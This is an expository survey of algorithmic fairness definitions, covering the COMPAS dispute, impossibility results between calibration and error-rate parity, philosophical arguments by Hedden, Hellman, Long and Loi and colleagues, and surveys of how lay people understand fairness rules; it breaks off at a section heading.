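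Criminal history does not account for all of the gap in false positives between Black and white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

Chouldechova calculated that a court could keep the predictive value at 59% for Black defendants and lower their false positive rate to that of white defendants, but it would then miss around 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Alternatively, the court could let the predictive values differ, for example by using separate cutoffs, which she thinks may be preferable in some cases. If both error rates for Black defendants exactly matched those for white defendants, a high score would be stronger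 evidence of reoffending for Black defendants, because about 70% of those with high scores would reoffend, compared with 59% of white defendants with high scores.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in constructing ProPublica's dataset had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects predictive parity, because the share of high scorers who reoffend depends on how many reoffenders the data contain. It hardly changes ProPublica's error rates, because each rate covers only reoffenders or only non-reoffenders.

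Neither side could observe reoffending directly. According to figures Chouldechova cites, American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so some people recorded as non-reoffenders probably did offend again. If the police catch offenders of one race more often than those of the other, the error rates, predictive values and base rates could all be misleading.

### Accepting small differences

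Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the conflict matters much less in practice because most practitioners would accept a small difference between groups instead of exact equality. They asked how often the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the share of selected people who are qualified can all be similar across groups at once.

They first counted the combinations of rates that fit Chouldechova's equation, in steps of one percentage point. With no tolerance, all 3,640 combinations they found required equal base rates. With a tolerance of ten points, they found 199,314 combinations. Even a tolerance of five points allowed many combinations when the base rates differed by less than 20 points, particularly when both were near 50%.

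They then looked for such combinations in five real datasets, including school exams in Ukraine, loans in Taiwan and census data from New York. For each dataset they searched for a list of people, of a given length, that kept all three gaps small without lowering the share of correct selections, which they capped at 70%. They found at least one suitable length in 29 of 32 cases. One failure was a Ukrainian exam in German, where the base rates were 27% among rural pupils and 9% among urban ones. The search succeeded for travel times in New York, even though the base rates differed more between racial groups, by almost 21 points, because they were closer to 50%.

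This is useful evidence that moderate differences in base rates need not produce large conflicts, but weaker evidence that an institution can avoid those conflicts. The researchers compiled the lists knowing everyone's outcome, whereas a bank or an employer has to choose beforehand. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that suitable selections exist, and that finding a model to make them is a further problem.

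The result also depends on measuring differences in percentage points. Suppose the employer in the running example has only 12 places and fills them with 6 qualified and 2 unqualified people from group A, and 3 qualified and 1 unqualified from group B. The true positive rate is 10% in both groups, and 75% of those selected from each are qualified. The false positive rates are 5% and 1.4%, a difference of less than four points, so the employer meets all three conditions if differences of up to five points are allowed. Yet an unqualified applicant from group A is three and a half times as likely to be selected as one from group B. Bell and colleagues found that shorter lists make the three conditions easier to satisfy and attribute this to the higher share of correct selections on those lists. But shorter lists also make the false positive rates small, which limits how many points they can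 differ by.

Kleinberg and colleagues define approximate equality by ratios, which is one reason their conclusion sounds much more pessimistic. Neither measure is always better. For an employer with 12 places, a two-to-one ratio means two unqualified people instead of one, and hardly anyone would complain. For a lender with millions of applicants, the same ratio could affect many people.

Tool 2's false positive rates differ by 21 points, well outside the tolerance. To reduce the difference to five points while still meeting the other two conditions exactly and selecting 80% of qualified applicants, about 95% of the people it selects would have to be qualified, up from 80%. With base rates as far apart as 60% and 30%, tolerance therefore helps mostly when the tool is already very accurate or selects few people.

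### Keeping calibration and one error rate

Another way to weaken the demands is to drop one of them. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, keep calibration and require only one average score to match between groups, either that of qualified people or that of unqualified people. They also allow a weighted combination of the two kinds of error. They prove that calibrated scores can sometimes match on one of these measures, but can't match on two unless the predictions are perfect.

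Their method worsens the scores of the group that has the better ones by picking some of its members at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate. If 60% of group A is qualified, about 60% of the people picked will be too, so giving each of them a score of 60% keeps the scores calibrated. Suppose qualified applicants have an average score of 73% in group A and 66.5% in group B. The employer can close this gap by replacing the scores of a random half of group A with 60%. But that also raises the average score of unqualified people in group A from about 41% to 50%, while in group B it stays at 14%, so the gap between unqualified people in the two groups widens.

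With the actual scores in the running example, even this is impossible. Qualified applicants in group B average 55%. The least informative calibrated scores the employer could give group A would be 60% for all 100 applicants, and the qualified ones would still average 60%.

Pleiss and colleagues met the same obstacle with COMPAS. They wanted Black and white defendants who did not reoffend to have the same average score, but this would have required scores for white defendants that were less accurate than giving each of them the group's base rate. In data on income, they could equalize the average error for men and women with high incomes, but this widened the gap between men and women with low incomes. The adjustment did little harm only in data on heart disease, because the weighted errors for middle-aged people and seniors were already similar.

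They found their own method unsatisfactory because few doctors or judges would agree to ignore what they know about a person because of a coin toss. They also proved that no calibrated alternative would make fewer errors unless someone can improve the predictions for the worse-served group. Better predictions are therefore the most attractive remedy, if the institution can get the information it needs.

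### Changing the decision or the base rates

All of these results take the base rates and the decision as given. An institution can sometimes change one or the other.

The harm done by a given gap in error rates depends on the decision the scores are used to make. Chouldechova gives a formula for the case where people with high scores receive longer sentences than people with low scores. Among defendants who don't reoffend, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra 12 months, Black defendants who don't reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who don't reoffend. With an extra month, the difference would be about six days.

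A court could also use high scores to offer people help, such as treatment for addiction, instead of punishing them. A false positive would then be someone who receives help without needing it. The court would have to worry about false negatives instead. At ProPublica's cutoff, 48% of white defendants who reoffend would go without help, compared with 28% of Black defendants who reoffend.

The conflict also matters less where everyone wants an accurate prediction, as in the diabetes example. Paulus and Kent point out that some medical decisions are different, because patients competing for a transplant or an intensive care bed have conflicting interests, as job applicants do.

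Bargh and colleagues suggest reducing the differences in base rates by addressing their social causes. If training raised group B's base rate from 30% to 50%, 80% of the people selected from that group by a tool with Tool 1's error rates would be qualified, close to the 86% in group A. But few employers could achieve this alone, and it would come too late to help the people applying now.

An employer can do more to reduce its own uncertainty. Suppose it gives the perfect test to the 122 applicants who scored between 30% and 70%, hires those who pass, and also hires the 30 people in group A who scored 90%. It would then select every qualified applicant in both groups, along with three unqualified applicants from group A. The false positive rates would be 7.5% in group A and 0% in group B, and 95% of those selected from group A and 100% of those from group B would be qualified. The employer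 would still select 63% of group A and 30% of group B, because better information can't make the selection rates similar when the base rates are so different.

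## Arguments over which definition expresses fairness

If fairness required both equalized odds and predictive parity, an employer whose applicants had different base rates could almost never be fair. Some researchers accept this conclusion. Hedden rejects it in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that most of the conflicting definitions are not requirements of fairness. The paper considers eleven criteria, including all the main ones discussed so far, and concludes that only calibration within groups might be a requirement.

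Hedden is concerned only with treating people unfairly because of the group they belong to. An interviewer who rejects someone for poor eye contact may be unfair in some other way.

### People, coins and rooms

Suppose everyone receives a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%.

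The argument has three premises:

1. If fairness requires a criterion, every fair algorithm meets it.
2. The coin algorithm is fair. It ignores the room and uses only the label, which is the relevant fact and has no connection with the room. No other algorithm could be expected to predict better.
3. With some sets of coins, the algorithm fails ten of the eleven criteria at once.

It follows that fairness requires none of those ten.

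To show that the third premise is true, Hedden puts 20 people in each room. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have 60% coins and 10 have 40% coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels say, the results are as follows:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 50% | 50% |
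| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Correct among predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |
| Correct among predictions of tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions overall | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 31% | 48% |

Every row except the first differs between the rooms. The other two criteria, which compare ratios, also fail. The false positive rate is three times the false negative rate in room A and equal to it in room B. The algorithm predicts 1.2 heads for each actual head in room A and exactly one in room B. Only calibration holds, because each score is the coin's real chance of landing heads.

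Predictive parity and equal error rates both fail here because of infra-marginality. Most of the coins in room A have a chance of heads far from 50%, which makes them easy to predict, while those in room B are all close to 50%. The impossibility theorems do not explain the failures, since the base rates are equal. Because predictive parity fails too, the argument also counts against Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, insofar as that defence treated predictive parity as the test of fairness.

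Hedden argues that even if we attached prizes and penalties to the predictions, the algorithm still would not treat anyone worse because of their room. This responds to a possible objection that predictions about coins cannot be unfair because nothing depends on them.

The second premise is hard to deny, but the gaps between the rooms arise by chance. If thousands of people were randomly assigned to each room, the rooms would almost certainly have nearly the same mix of coins, and the algorithm would come close to meeting all ten criteria. Lasting gaps between large groups in real life do not arise by chance in this way. This does not refute the argument, since one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not always required, but it limits what the example can show about race or sex.

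### Why people may not be like coins

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue that predicting what a person will do from other people's records is morally different from predicting a coin toss from earlier tosses of the same coin. The developers of COMPAS used records of thousands of other defendants because a court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times. The paper compares two car insurers. One sets a driver's premium using only that driver's record, while the other also uses the records of similar people, such as drivers of the same age, and so makes careful drivers pay for what others have done.

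Viganò and colleagues hold that people have a claim to be treated as individuals, though other considerations can outweigh it. For example, a doctor in an emergency should use statistics about similar patients if that improves the chance of saving someone. But when an institution overrides the claim for such benefits, fairness may also require it to keep the harm from its mistakes in proportion between groups, and equalized odds might be the right way to do so. Viganò and colleagues argue only that a case about coins cannot rule out equalized odds.

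Critics such as Frederick Schauer doubt that the distinction is clear, because even a judgement based on one person's record relies on generalizations. Viganò and colleagues reply that generalizing from a person's own past is different from generalizing from other people's.

Even if they are right about this, their reply is incomplete. Hedden describes a second version of the case, in which we take any calibrated algorithm, such as one that predicts loan defaults, and randomly assign the borrowers to two rooms. The algorithm could learn entirely from other people's records, and its error rates could still differ between the rooms. If judging people by others' records is wrong, it wrongs the borrowers in both rooms, so we would need another reason to think the lender owes the two rooms equal error rates.

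### Groups that matter socially

The rooms also differ from races or sexes because nothing else in people's lives depends on which room they are in, as Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) argue in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. They are concerned with socially salient groups, meaning groups whose perceived membership affects how people deal with each other in many areas of life. Unequal error rates could therefore be harmless between two rooms but unfair between two races.

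Loi and colleagues imagine courts that convict 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men. They think this is unfair, at least until someone justifies it, even if the gap comes from something reliably associated with race rather than from race itself. They disagree with Fabian Beigang, who describes an algorithm that makes more mistakes about young people and therefore about an ethnic group with many young members. Beigang considers the algorithm fair to the ethnic group, whereas Loi and colleagues consider it unfair to that group as well.

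This reply is better than the one about individual records because it explains how the rooms differ from disadvantaged groups. Someone in room B has bad luck once, while a member of a disadvantaged group may face the same kind of gap from an employer, a lender and a court.

Hedden can agree that such gaps are bad and still deny that the algorithm is at fault. The fault may lie in society or in how institutions use the predictions. A congestion charge, for example, can reduce traffic but take a larger share of poor drivers' income. A city could keep the charge and address the inequality by cutting taxes for low earners. Similarly, a court could keep an accurate score and change the threshold for detention. Hedden accepts that there may be good reason to change or abandon even a fair algorithm when no such remedy is available. For an institution in that position, the dispute may make little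 practical difference.

Hedden also accepts that failing one of the ten criteria can be evidence of unfairness. If a lender rejects far more creditworthy women than creditworthy men, it may be basing its decisions on sex or a proxy for it. The strength of this evidence depends on the base rates and on how many people in each group have outcomes that are easy to predict.

People who want both calibration and equalized odds could also weaken calibration. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker condition called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies it, but unlike calibration, it is compatible with equalized odds in some nontrivial cases. To resolve the conflict this way, one would have to show that Spanning keeps whatever made calibration seem necessary for fairness.

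### The case for error rates

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that predictive parity is relevant to what we should believe about a person, while error rates are relevant to what we should do to them, which is usually what fairness concerns. For example, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should vote to acquit John of a crime but find him liable if Bill sues for damages. The right vote differs, even though the juror's belief is the same, because convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than wrongly making someone pay damages.

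A loss of predictive parity can also favour the group for which the predictions are less reliable. Hellman imagines an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Before deciding whether it is unfair to men, we would want to know whether their marks are too low or too high. That seems right, although beliefs and actions are not so easy to separate in the workplace. A manager who knows that a shortlist is less reliable for group B may treat recruits from that group with more suspicion.

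Hellman's own measure, error ratio parity, is met when groups have the same ratio between their false positive and false negative rates, even if the rates themselves differ. The ratio is meant to show how an institution weighs the two kinds of mistake. Airport security stops many harmless passengers to avoid missing one terrorist. Criminal courts do the opposite, following the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Hellman argues that an institution should not apply the first standard to one race and the second to another, or "treat blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen". By ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate of COMPAS was 1.6 times its false negative rate for Black defendants and about half its false negative rate for white defendants.

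But an institution can weigh mistakes the same way for everyone and still produce different ratios. The employer that used a single 45% threshold had a false positive rate of 45% and a false negative rate of 10% in group A, a ratio of 4.5. In group B, the rates were 22.9% and 20%, a ratio of 1.1. Hellman recognizes this problem, which is another effect of infra-marginality. The ratio also does not measure how common mistakes are. A tool with error rates of 10% and 10% in one group and 40% and 40% in another has equal ratios, but it serves the second group far worse.

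For the first of these reasons, Hellman treats a difference in ratios as a sign of possible unfairness, especially towards a group that has suffered discrimination. It should prompt a check on whether the data are accurate, since arrest records, for example, partly reflect where the police look for crime. It should also prompt a check on whether the algorithm compounds an earlier injustice. Suppose people abused as children are more likely to reoffend, and a parole board therefore keeps them in prison longer. The board may be right about the risk, but it is treating them worse because they were wronged before. An employer that relies on qualifications from the college that excluded group B does something similar, even if its test is perfect.

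Hellman compares only the people whom the algorithm scores, but Aziz Huq thinks the comparison should consider whether the tool benefits or harms the racial minority as a whole. Much violent crime happens within racial groups, so a tool that wrongly detains more Black defendants may also protect more Black people from violence. Huq's question is important for deciding whether to adopt the tool, but a wrongly detained defendant could reasonably say that benefits to other people do not make the detention fair.

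Hellman's preferred remedy is a more accurate algorithm, even if that means using race to decide which facts to consider. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants. An algorithm that ignores race would have to treat it the same way for both groups. Hellman argues that American law restricts this use of race less than many developers believe.

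### Whose chances an error rate describes

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Researchers often describe a trade-off between calibration and equal false positive rates, but Long questions the underlying assumption that both are worth having.

Suppose a teacher marks two classes by the same standard, and one class hands in more papers on the border between an A and a B. The teacher will probably give an A to a larger share of the papers that deserve a B in that class, so its false positive rate will be higher. The higher rate comes from what the other students wrote. A student with a B paper has no reason to prefer that class, because the same paper would get the same mark in either one.

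The same is true of the employer with the 45% threshold, which selects 18 of the 40 unqualified people in group A. Suppose 40 more people from group A apply, all scoring 0%. The employer rejects them, and group A's false positive rate falls from 45% to 22.5%, almost the same as group B's 22.9%. Nobody who had already applied is better or worse off. If the original gap was unfair to someone, it is hard to explain how these applications could have removed the unfairness.

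True positive rates can change in the same way. If 30 more people from group B applied, all of them certain to be qualified, the group's true positive rate would rise from 80% to 90% and match group A's. The employer would then satisfy equal opportunity, but it would still reject the same six qualified people from group B who score 30%.

The objection does not apply when a person's group directly affects their chances. If an employer chose people by lottery and entered everyone from group A twice, an applicant from group B could truthfully say that they would have had a better chance in group A. An auditor who finds a gap in error rates therefore has to find out whether group membership directly caused it.

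Loi and colleagues adapt another marking example from Long, with more extreme numbers. A grader gives an A to 300 of 303 Muslim students and to 3 of 303 Buddhist students. In both groups, two-thirds of the As and two-thirds of the Bs are correct. But among students who deserved an A, 200 of 201 Muslim students received one, compared with 2 of 102 Buddhist students.

These figures are very suspicious, but they do not prove that the grader was unfair. About two-thirds of the Muslim students and one-third of the Buddhist students deserved an A, so a grader who never read the papers and gave each student the grade that most students of their religion deserved would have produced almost the same results. The case supports the view that unequal error rates can be strong evidence of unfairness without being unfair in themselves.

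### Fair equality of chances

Loi and colleagues think an auditor cannot choose a statistical definition without first deciding what justifies giving some people more than others. Their principle, fair equality of chances, requires people who are equal in that respect to have the same expected benefit, whatever socially salient group they belong to:

E(U | J = j, G = A) = E(U | J = j, G = B), for every value of j.

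Here E is the average, U is the benefit or harm to the person, and J is whatever justifies a difference in benefits, such as need, effort or merit. The principle does not specify J, which has to come from a separate view about what people deserve or need.

Different choices of J and U lead to different definitions. Loi and colleagues prove the first two rows below, and the others follow from the same equation:

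| What justifies a difference (J) | Benefit (U) | Resulting definition |
|---|---|---|
| Being qualified | Selection | Equalized odds |
| The decision | The true outcome | Equal predictive values for the selected and the rejected |
| Nothing about the applicants | Selection | Equal selection rates |
| Holding a required licence | Selection | Conditional parity |
| The score | Selection | Equal chances for people with equal scores, as under a single threshold |
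| The score | The true outcome | The weaker version of calibration |

If only qualified applicants have a claim to equal chances, the first row reduces to equal opportunity.

Suppose a city gives cash to families to keep children in school, and a payment is justified only if the child would otherwise leave early. The benefit is the payment, so the principle requires equalized odds. Suppose also that the city's algorithm had the same counts as Tool 1, with "qualified" now meaning that the child would leave early without a payment. Among the children it turned down, 27% in group A, which has the greater need, would leave early, compared with 10% in group B. Loi and colleagues admit that this may seem odd, but they accept it because every definition has some unwelcome result when base rates differ.

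Loi and colleagues' example for predictive values is a company that lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars. After ten hours of test driving, it advises each person to race or not to race. Suppose people whom the company encouraged to race have a claim to be protected from a fatal crash, but people who race after a warning do not. The advice then justifies differences in the benefit, which is survival. Among people who received the same advice, the risk of death should be the same in each group. Loi and colleagues concede that they chose an unusual moral view to make the example work. Insurance is a more ordinary case, since people who pay the same premium could reasonably expect the same average payout whatever their group.

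Hiring fits this pattern poorly. Applicants want to be selected, and the employer's decision to select someone cannot itself justify selecting them. The principle therefore gives applicants little reason to demand predictive parity.

The principle is also fairly undemanding about how individuals are treated, because it compares averages. With the 45% threshold, a qualified applicant who scores 90% is certain to be selected and one who scores 30% is certain to be rejected. John Broome's stricter theory would give people with equally strong claims equal chances, by lottery if necessary. Loi and colleagues consider this too demanding for algorithms, which mostly do not choose at random. They would allow differences in individuals' chances as long as those differences do not together disadvantage a socially salient group.

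Long's student could still ask why a group's average should matter to someone whose own mark would not change. Loi and colleagues appeal to intuitions about cases such as the wrongly convicted men, and to how well the principle fits those intuitions, but they offer no deeper argument that inequality between groups matters in itself. Readers who think fairness is owed only to individuals will probably not be persuaded.

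### Theories of equal opportunity

People debated what justifies unequal results long before machine learning. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) connects the statistical definitions with several theories of equal opportunity. A libertarian theory leaves employers free to use any algorithm and any information they have obtained legitimately. Formal equality of opportunity requires employers to judge everyone by the same relevant qualifications, regardless of how people acquired them. Substantive equality of opportunity also requires that everyone have a fair chance to become qualified.

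Heidari and colleagues focus on two substantive theories. The first comes from John Rawls, who held that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their background. The second is a form of luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of bad luck. This form follows the economist John Roemer and measures people's effort by their rank among others in the same circumstances.

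Suppose years of education measure effort. Alice and Bob each have five years, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On the Rawlsian theory, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects. On the luck egalitarian theory, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because she ranks first among the women and he ranks first among the men. Bob could then end up with a worse job than Alice despite having the same education.

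To apply these theories to algorithms, Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as what they receive minus what they ought to receive on the basis of effort. "Effort" here includes anything for which a person can fairly be held accountable. The definitions then differ in what they assume about it:

- Equal selection rates follow from the Rawlsian theory if everyone deserves the same.
- Equalized odds follow from the Rawlsian theory if the true outcome measures what people deserve.
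- Equal predictive values follow from the luck egalitarian theory if the prediction itself measures what people deserve.

The last one needs a different theory because the Rawlsian version requires a measure of effort that neither the tool nor people's circumstances can affect, and a prediction depends on the tool.

The mapping makes the assumptions easier to question. In the running example, equalized odds would be Rawlsian only if qualification depended on the applicants' own talent and effort. If the college had excluded group B, it would not, so Tool 1 could satisfy equalized odds without giving equally talented people in group B the prospects Rawls thought they should have.

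A luck egalitarian employer might respond by selecting the best 45 people from each group. This would equalize selection rates without assuming that all applicants deserve the same, because it rewards people for doing well compared with others who faced the same obstacles. But it assumes that the groups differ only because of those obstacles, which the employer may be unable to check.

### Trusting the measurements or assuming the groups are alike

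Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian describe a similar choice in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They distinguish the qualities an institution cares about, such as ability, from the things it can measure, such as test scores. The institution has to assume something about how the two are related. It can assume that "what you see is what you get", so that measured differences reflect real ones. Or it can assume that "we're all equal", so that the groups are alike underneath and any large difference in the measurements comes from how society treated people or how they were measured.

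Under the first assumption, it makes sense to treat people with similar measurements similarly. Under the second, doing so can turn bias in the measurements into discrimination, so it makes more sense to equalize results between groups. Data on measurements and decisions alone cannot show which assumption is true, because nobody observes the underlying qualities directly.

The running example made the first assumption by giving everyone a perfect test. Suppose instead that the 60% and 30% figures came from managers' records, which were right about group A but wrong about group B, where 60 people could also do the job. Tool 2 selects only 30 people from group B, so it would select at most half of the group's qualified members, compared with 80% in group A. Tool 1 could select at most 63% of group B's qualified members, and Tool 3 at most 75%. Tool 3 would then no longer clearly favour group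 B, since it selects 70% of the qualified people in group A.

A better test could show that the managers' records were wrong, but it could not settle whether an employer should make up for what a college did. Luck egalitarians ask a question closer to the second one.

### Judging the three tools

On Hedden's view, an auditor could not tell from the counts alone whether Tools 1, 2 and 3 are fair, because each tool's counts could result from calibrated scores and a single threshold of 50%. For example, Tool 3 would select 45% of each group if 45 people in group A scored 93% and the rest scored 33%, while 45 people in group B scored 60% and the rest scored 5%. The auditor would have to examine the scores and how the tool produced them. If the employer had instead equalized selection rates by using a different threshold for each group, Hedden could call the scores fair and ask separately whether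 the thresholds were justified.

By Hellman's measure, Tool 1 raises no concern, because the false positive and false negative rates are equal in both groups. With Tool 2, the false positive rate is 1.5 times the false negative rate in group A and 0.4 times in group B, so unqualified applicants from group A get the benefit of the doubt more often. Tool 3 has a much larger difference in the other direction, with ratios of 0.25 in group A and 2.6 in group B. If group B has suffered discrimination, Hellman would have more reason to investigate Tool 2, despite its smaller difference, because it could be adding to the earlier injustice.

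Long's argument means that the gap in false positive rates under Tool 2 is not by itself a reason to prefer Tool 1.

Under fair equality of chances, Tool 1 is the right choice if being qualified justifies selection and unqualified people also have a claim to equal chances. If only qualified people have a claim, Tools 1 and 2 are both acceptable. If nothing about the applicants justifies a difference, only Tool 3 is acceptable. None of the three has equal predictive values for both the selected and the rejected.

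The arguments favour Tools 1 and 2 over Tool 3 when an employer has a reliable test and the job is one that people must be able to do from the first day, whether or not the views of the people affected should count in the choice. The case for Tool 3 is stronger when the records are doubtful or the institution helped create the gap. The choice between Tools 1 and 2 depends mainly on the claims of unqualified applicants. In hiring, these claims seem weak, because it is hard to see what right unqualified applicants have to be hired by mistake. In court, where a false positive can mean detention, the people affected by a similar gap have a very strong claim to be released.

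## Whether lay people understand the definitions

An employer who wanted to know which of the three tools applicants consider fair could ask them to choose between the tools, or could explain the definitions and ask which one they prefer. The second approach helps only if applicants can follow the explanation. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) argue for it in *EARN Fairness*, because people who never see the definitions may make choices that don't reflect their real views. The researchers built an interactive system to explain the definitions and tried it with 18 people who had no training in AI.

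### A test of four rules

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020), which reports two online surveys of American adults. The surveys avoided talk of algorithms and presented each definition as a rule for making fair decisions. In the first, 147 people read about equal selection rates. In the hiring version, the "fraction of applicants who receive job offers that are female" had to equal the fraction of all applicants who were female, and likewise for men. If 30 of 100 applicants were women, 3 of 10 job offers would go to women. Other participants read the same rule applied to awards for employees or lollipops for children's art projects, and comprehension scores did not clearly differ between the versions.

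Everyone then answered nine questions while the rule stayed on the screen. In the hiring version, they were roughly as follows:

1. If 100 men and 200 women apply and 10 men receive offers, how many women must receive them? (20, from four options.)
2. When can more women than men receive offers? (When more women apply, from four options. Two of the wrong answers were that the women are better qualified or interview better.)
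3. Can a man and a woman with similar qualifications be treated differently? (Yes.)
4. If some unqualified women receive offers, must the men who receive offers also be unqualified? (No.)
5. If all the men are unqualified, must some of them still receive offers? (Yes.)
6. Does the rule always let the manager choose only the most qualified applicants? (No.)
7. Questions 7 to 9 each showed a possible outcome for four women and two men. Does it follow the rule? (Yes for one, no for two.)

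The average score was 6.2 out of 9. Someone who guessed every time would average 4, because seven of the questions had two possible answers and the other two had four. The participants' average was therefore a little less than halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

Scores also varied widely between people. Those who could explain the rule correctly in their own words averaged 7.7, while those who explained it wrongly averaged 4.2, about what guessing would give. Of the 146 people who said how they had answered, 57 said they relied at least partly on their own ideas of a correct decision, and this group averaged less than 5. Saha and colleagues think most of them did this because they had not understood the rule, not because they objected to it.

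The second study tested 349 people on hiring alone. It gave each of them one of four rules at random, with pictures of the applicants. Three of the rules depend on who is qualified, so Saha and colleagues invented an outside firm that follows every applicant for a year, including the rejected ones, and finds out who performs well. The firm plays the same part as the perfect test in the running example. The rules required men and women to have the same:

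- fraction of candidates who receive offers (equal selection rates);
- fraction of qualified candidates who do not receive offers (equal false negative rates, which is equal opportunity in another form);
- fraction of unqualified candidates who receive offers (equal false positive rates);
- fractions of both these kinds of mistake (equalized odds).

The nine questions did not form a consistent test in the second study. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far people who do well on one question also do well on the others, was 0.38, down from 0.71 in the first study. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Alpha was low partly because the same question can be easy under one rule and hard under another, but it was also below 0.7 for each rule separately. Saha and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that fitted badly, a different set for each rule, and scored each person by the share of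 the remaining questions they answered correctly.

| Rule | Alpha with all nine questions | Questions kept | Average score from guessing | Score compared with equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 0.64 | 7 | 0.43 | – |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.49 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.05 lower |
| Equalized odds | 0.62 | 8 | 0.44 | 0.08 lower |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.39 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.11 lower |

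The differences in the last column are adjusted for education. The average score across all four rules was 0.53, only about a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. This suggests that many participants had little idea what their rule required.

Saha and colleagues conclude that equal false negative rates were the hardest to understand, and this was the only rule whose score differed significantly from that for equal selection rates. Two problems with the questions weaken this evidence. Guessing gives a lower score on the four questions kept for this rule than on those for equal selection rates, which could account for up to half of the gap. One of the four also contained a mistake. It asked when the employer could have rejected a larger number of qualified women than qualified men, and the correct answer under the rule is when more of the women are qualified. But the survey explained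 this option as meaning that more women had low sales, which is the opposite of qualified, so a careful reader might well have rejected it.

If the four groups were about the same size, the average scores were roughly 0.59 for equal selection rates, 0.54 for equal false positive rates, 0.51 for equalized odds and 0.48 for equal false negative rates. Compared with guessing, people would then have done best with equal selection rates and about equally badly with the other three. The three rules that depend on qualification therefore seem harder to understand than equal selection rates, but it seems less safe to single out one of them as the hardest.

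*Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024) also found poor understanding. Only 1,533 of the 4,000 people surveyed in four countries answered at least half of the comprehension questions correctly.

### Education, confidence and approval

Education mattered more than the choice of rule. In the second study, people with at least a bachelor's degree scored 0.14 higher than people who had not finished high school. Finishing high school alone made no difference. About 43% of the participants had a degree, compared with 29% in the census figures the researchers used, so the American public would probably have scored slightly lower. Saha and colleagues worry that the people whom biased algorithms are most likely to harm may also be the least able to argue about them.

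People were poor judges of their own understanding. In the second study, the typical participant agreed with the statement "I am confident I know how to apply the hiring rule", but participants' confidence was unrelated to their scores. In the first study, the two were moderately related. Asking people whether they understand a definition may therefore not be enough to identify those who don't.

People who understood a rule better tended to like it less. In the first study, people who disagreed with equal selection rates averaged 7.0 on the nine questions, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed. The relationship was much weaker in the second study, where a person's score had a correlation of −0.11 with both liking the rule and agreeing with it, so the score would hardly help to predict their opinion.

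Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule can see its drawbacks. For example, someone who answers question 6 correctly has noticed that equal selection rates may prevent a manager from choosing only the best applicants. Alternatively, people who don't understand a rule may agree with it because someone has told them it is a fairness rule. Either way, some of a definition's approval in a survey probably comes from people who don't know what it requires.

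### Why equal opportunity is hard to grasp

To check equal opportunity, an auditor must know which applicants are qualified, which isn't necessary for checking equal selection rates. Participants who read about equal opportunity had to accept that a firm would track people it never hired, and then ignore the unqualified applicants before counting. Those who read about equal selection rates didn't see this part of the story.

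The wording added to the difficulty because Saha and colleagues stated the rule in terms of the qualified people an employer rejects rather than those it selects. In one question, the employer rejects 90 of 100 qualified men, so the rule requires it to reject 180 of 200 qualified women. Several participants commented that they couldn't see why qualified candidates were not being hired. That is a sensible complaint about the employer, but it doesn't affect whether the employer followed the rule. The rule might have been easier to accept if it had asked for the same share of qualified men and women to receive offers, but the study did not try this wording.

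People may also mistake equal opportunity for predictive parity, because "80% of qualified people are selected" is easy to misremember as "80% of selected people are qualified". Their answers about Tool 1 would reveal the mistake, because only 63% of the people it selects in group B are qualified. But they could still judge Tool 2 correctly on either definition, because both percentages are 80% in both groups.

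Psychologists have studied this kind of confusion mostly with medical tests. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives a standard example in which 10,000 women attend breast cancer screening. Of the 100 who have cancer, 80 test positive, as do 950 of the 9,900 who don't have it. A woman with cancer therefore has an 80% chance of testing positive, but only 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive, or about 8%, have cancer. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* notes that physicians as well as lay people have difficulty with such problems.

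Saha and colleagues did not test whether people confuse the two chances when reading about hiring. The medical studies make it likely that many would, especially if the explanation uses percentages.

### Counting people instead of using percentages

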